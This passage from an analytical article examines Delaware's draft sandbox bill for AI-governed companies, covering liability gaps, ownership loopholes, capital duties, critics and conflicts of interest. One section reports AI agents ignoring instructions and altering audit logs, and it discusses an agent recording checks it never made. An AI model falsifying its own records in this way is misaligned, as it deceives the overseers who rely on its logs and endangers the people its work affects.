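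Each trial can last up to 24 months. The sandbox stays open for 30 months after it starts, and the act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. A company that entered a year after the sandbox opened would have at most 18 months for its trial.

People injured shortly before the act expires could have trouble suing. The draft gives some claimants three years to sue after a dissolved AIC publishes a notice, and the act may lapse before those three years are up. Delaware's general rule that liabilities survive the repeal of a statute would probably protect them, but a clause in the bill preserving their claims would be safer.

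Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that "we want to be able to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" and put it into the state's permanent law if the trial goes well, Spotlight Delaware reported.

### Whether an AIC could have no human behind it

Bayern's four-step method would fail with an AIC. When the founder withdrew at the fourth step, the company would have no member, and section 81-601 would dissolve it at once, without the 90-day period in the uniform LLC act. The operating agreement can't change this. An AIC would also dissolve at once if a human member died or a corporate member went bankrupt. Two AICs couldn't own each other either, because "An AIC may not be the member of an AIC."

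But a Delaware LLC can be the member, and the draft doesn't require that LLC to have a human owner or manager. If LoPucki is right that two ordinary LLCs can own each other, a founder could set up such a pair, make one of them the member of an AIC, and leave. A single LLC might be enough. She would form it, make it the AIC's member, and then transfer her own interest in the LLC to the AIC, so that the two owned each other. No AIC would be a member of another AIC, so this appears to comply with the wording of the ban.

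Several provisions would require some human involvement. The applicant must name a person as its contact with the committee, and the company's registered agent must have the name of a human "member representative". By accepting that post, the representative submits to the jurisdiction of Delaware courts in cases about the company. But the draft doesn't require her to supervise the AI agent or make her financially liable for what it does, so she could be a figurehead.

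The committee could refuse any applicant that has no human owner. Its application form must cover the applicant's "key personnel" and their past convictions, but the committee can choose whether to ask who owns the applicant. Ownership could also change after admission. If the AIC's certificate names an LLC as the member, the certificate remains accurate when the person who owns the LLC sells it or withdraws, so nobody has to file anything.

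As drafted, the bill prohibits an AIC without a member, but it still allows one that nobody ultimately owns. The bill could easily close this gap by requiring that at least one human control the member, and by dissolving the AIC if no human did.

### A $2 million company that causes $10 million of harm

Suppose an AIC supplies sandwiches to hospitals. It has $2 million in cash and no debts, and the Secretary of State has set its minimum capital at $1 million. Several patients become seriously ill because its agent skips the refrigeration checks, and they win $10 million in damages.

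If the member's limited liability holds, the patients collect the company's $2 million and the other $8 million goes unpaid. Section 81-303 supports that result. It provides the usual limited liability and, if the AIC had adequate capital when the harm occurred, also bars courts from treating the AIC as the member's instrument or applying the ordinary rules that make people liable for their agents. This AIC had twice its minimum capital, although the patients could argue that $2 million was never enough for a business that feeds sick people.

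Section 81-402, however, requires the member to make whatever further contributions are "necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". The patients' award changes the calculation:

| | Before the illness | After the award | After the member restores the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $2 million | $2 million | Just over $11 million |
| Debts | None | $10 million | $10 million |
| Minimum capital | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
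| Amount that assets must exceed | $1 million | $11 million | $11 million |

The member would have to contribute more than $9 million. Section 81-403 lets a creditor of the AIC enforce that obligation, and the patients are now creditors. Once the member had paid, the company could pay the patients in full and still have its minimum capital, so limited liability would not have saved the member any money.

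The member's lawyers would reply that section 81-303 protects the member from the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". That section also tests whether the company had adequate capital at the time of the harm, which would make little sense if the top-up duty always covered the shortfall. They could also point to section 81-604, which, after dissolution, limits what claimants can recover from the member to the assets the member received from the company.

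The patients would answer that they are enforcing a separate debt that the member owes to the company. A duty to restore capital is useful mainly after a loss, so a reading that ended the duty after a large loss would make it of little use. The operating agreement can't protect the member, because it may not restrict the rights the act gives to outsiders.

On the wording alone, the patients seem to have the better argument, because the draft plainly creates the obligation and expressly lets creditors enforce it. But Zeberkiewicz, who drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would enter the sandbox to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. A judge who took that as the bill's purpose could well decide for the member. The legislature should settle which reading applies before it passes anything, because the two differ by more than $9 million in this example.

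According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the protection they expect. The capital clauses are a good reason to share her doubt.

Existing Delaware law doesn't create the same problem. In one Delaware case, a judge let a lender pursue an LLC's co-founder who had never paid in the capital meant to repay the loan. The LLC Act lets creditors enforce a member's obligation of this kind. The co-founder had accepted the obligation in the LLC's own agreement, and it covered a particular contribution. The AIC draft imposes the obligation by statute, with no upper limit.

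A cautious parent company could avoid most of this risk by forming an LLC to act as the AIC's member. The applicant must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but it does not have to keep that capital afterwards. If the LLC had only $1 million left when the patients sued, they would collect that and the AIC's $2 million, leaving $7 million unpaid even on the reading that favours them. The parent would ordinarily not owe the rest because it is not the AIC's member. Fasken asks whether the law should also require insurance or a parent company's guarantee. Either would fill this gap if the amount reflected the damage the business could do.

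### When the member loses its protection

The patients might also hold the member liable by showing that it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines this phrase to include a violation by someone who "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, so a careless violation could qualify as well as a deliberate one.

Combined with the presumptions about knowledge, this definition could make almost any violation by an AIC wilful. The company would count as knowing whatever its agent could work out, and a modern agent can work out that food law requires refrigeration. The member's protection would then depend on whether they had "used" the company to break the law. A member who told the agent to cut costs by ignoring the checks has clearly done so, but this is less clear for a member who never read the temperature alerts.

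The draft also keeps the member responsible for its own conduct. If the firm that owns the AIC chose an agent it knew to be unreliable, the patients could sue the firm for its own negligence, just as they could sue a careless designer. They would have to prove the firm's negligence without relying on the AIC's presumed knowledge.

### People who never dealt with the company

Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee, told Delaware Public Media that the subcommittee had worked hard to protect every Delawarean from harm, partly by keeping AICs from doing business with the general public. The draft does this by defining a counterparty as an organisation, not an individual. An AIC in the sandbox couldn't run Bayern's vending machines, because the customers would be individuals.

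An AIC could still sell the same sandwiches to a hospital. The hospital would receive every disclosure and could refuse the deal, demand proof of insurance or inspect the kitchen. The patients would receive no disclosure and have no say. Members of the public can therefore be exposed to an AIC's products without being party to its contracts. People living near an AIC's warehouse would also have no disclosure and no say.

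The draft gives counterparties other advantages. The committee must consider whether a failed trial would hurt them, and a member whose trial fails must report what it has done to ensure they are not harmed. The applicant must describe risks to other people, but only officials would see that description, because the draft exempts records submitted to the committee from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn treats this exemption as the main question about the proposal's transparency. A neighbour could look up the AIC's name, member and stated purpose in the public register, but not the applicant's description of the risks to her.

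The opposite would make more sense, because a hospital has lawyers and can protect itself by contract, while a patient depends on the rules the state sets in advance.

### Critics of the liability shield

Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law at the University of Georgia, said there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm that AI-governed companies could cause. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, he hoped officials would keep hazardous businesses out, but said the proposal gave no way to be sure they would. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and that he didn't think a company would do that in the real world. The draft doesn't prevent such a company from applying, although a reactor would also need a federal licence, which Delaware can't waive.

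David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker of the University of California told the Financial Times that the bill might be an attempt to give Delaware businesses legal certainty about AI agents. But he thought the most likely result was "an overly generous liability shield" without a developed justification, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. State Representative Frank Burns, a Democrat, expects the shield to encourage companies to use riskier models.

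Patibanda-Sanchez rejected this description. "We're not trying to shield liability," she said. The state wanted to define who is liable when an agent misbehaves, she explained. Callahan argued at a June meeting that technology companies will use agents whatever Delaware does. He said that the bank Morgan Stanley, for example, was already giving agents access to its stock trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when such agents go wrong.

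Callahan's example doesn't show such a gap, because if an agent makes a bad trade on Morgan Stanley's behalf, the customer can sue Morgan Stanley, which has far more money than an AIC would. His argument is stronger for small or anonymous operators, whose victims might benefit from being able to sue a named company with a minimum amount of capital, but these operators are the least likely to apply to a state committee.

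The critics' complaint about generosity also needs qualifying, because an ordinary LLC already gives an owner limited liability with no committee, minimum capital or log. An AIC would suit someone who wanted exemptions from state rules, or protection from the argument that the agent was really acting for the owner. If courts enforced the duty to restore capital, an AIC would protect its owner less than an LLC does, and few businesses would want one. If they didn't enforce it, Baker's criticism would be about right. Either way, the sponsors haven't answered Hoffman's question, because they haven't named a useful business that can't operate without this form.

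A small trial could still produce knowledge that nobody has yet, such as how often agents break rules when running a real company under supervision. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state "would be irresponsible to ignore this", since so many businesses register there. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the last trial ending, and the report's value will depend on whether the committee reports failures as openly as successes.

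### Logs that an agent could falsify

The sponsors rely heavily on the log to make an agent's conduct visible, but the agent writes the log. Fasken cites recent reports of AI agents ignoring instructions and altering records and audit logs, and asks how anyone could confirm compliance if the agent can influence the evidence.

Griffith told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs. Fasken describes limits built into each agent. The June text requires neither, though the committee could impose both by rule or as a condition of admission.

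A lawyer who reviewed the log would catch an agent that openly recorded a violation, as Grok 4.7 did in its vending notes, but not one that recorded a refrigeration check it had never made. To catch a false entry, she would need evidence the agent couldn't edit, such as bank statements or readings sent straight from the refrigerator to the state. The bill could require every AIC to keep such records with an outside company. The presumption of knowledge already helps a little, because a claimant can rely on it even if the log doesn't record what the agent knew.

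### Who would gain from the law

Burns sees the AIC as a way to raise money from company registrations "by providing this liability shield". The sponsors are open about their interest in revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of entity would be "a really huge benefit to our state's revenues". After the billionaire Mark Cuban urged a state to let people form companies with an AI agent and a digital currency, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox. When the legislature approved work on the sandbox in 2025, Delaware News quoted Senator Stephanie Hansen as saying it would put Delaware "ahead of other states".

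The sandbox would raise very little. Application fees may only cover its costs, and each AIC would pay a tax of $1,000 a year. Delaware already collects more than $2 billion a year from companies, so it would need 20,000 AICs to increase that by 1 percent. The state would earn substantial revenue only if it made the form permanent and registered many AICs, which would be hard with a committee studying each one. This would tempt the state to declare the trial a success and then drop the slowest safeguards.

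The Secretary of State would be in an awkward position, because she would promote the product while also chairing the committee, running the sandbox and setting the minimum capital. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that she wrote the published plan with Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which is building the framework. Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid Norm Ai, under its legal name Nomos AI Inc., $10,000 for consulting in September. The company could earn far more if every AIC needed software like its own.

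Griffith said her subcommittee worked separately from the Secretary of State and had no role in choosing vendors. Its job was to ask how an AIC could be safe, and she said, "That work's done." Zeberkiewicz's firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, said practising lawyers had always helped to write Delaware's company statutes and that legislators make the decisions. That is true, and the lawyers' help has probably improved the state's company law. But their clients are mostly companies and investors, so hospital patients have nobody comparable to represent them in the drafting.

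### The inquiry in Congress

In late October 2026 Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Meyer about the proposal. He feared it could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*, he also warned of regulatory capture, in which businesses shape the rules to keep out competitors. He contrasted the openness Delaware promises for AI agents with the state's refusal to answer questions about Norm Ai. He requested, by 9 November, documents going back to January 2025, including officials' chats with AI systems.

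Meyer dismissed the letter's timing as political, since it came just before the midterm elections. He said the state would wait a few days and then do what was right for its people. His response didn't address Comer's point about transparency, which some Delaware Democrats share. Burns said concerns about AI were not partisan.

The Democrats won the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer will lose his post in January, when Delaware's legislators return. His inquiry may end then, though incoming Democratic chairs have promised their own investigations of AI companies. Burns is more worried that Congress could take over company law, which he thinks could end Delaware's whole registration business. A takeover would also stop the competition between states that LoPucki blames for lax rules.
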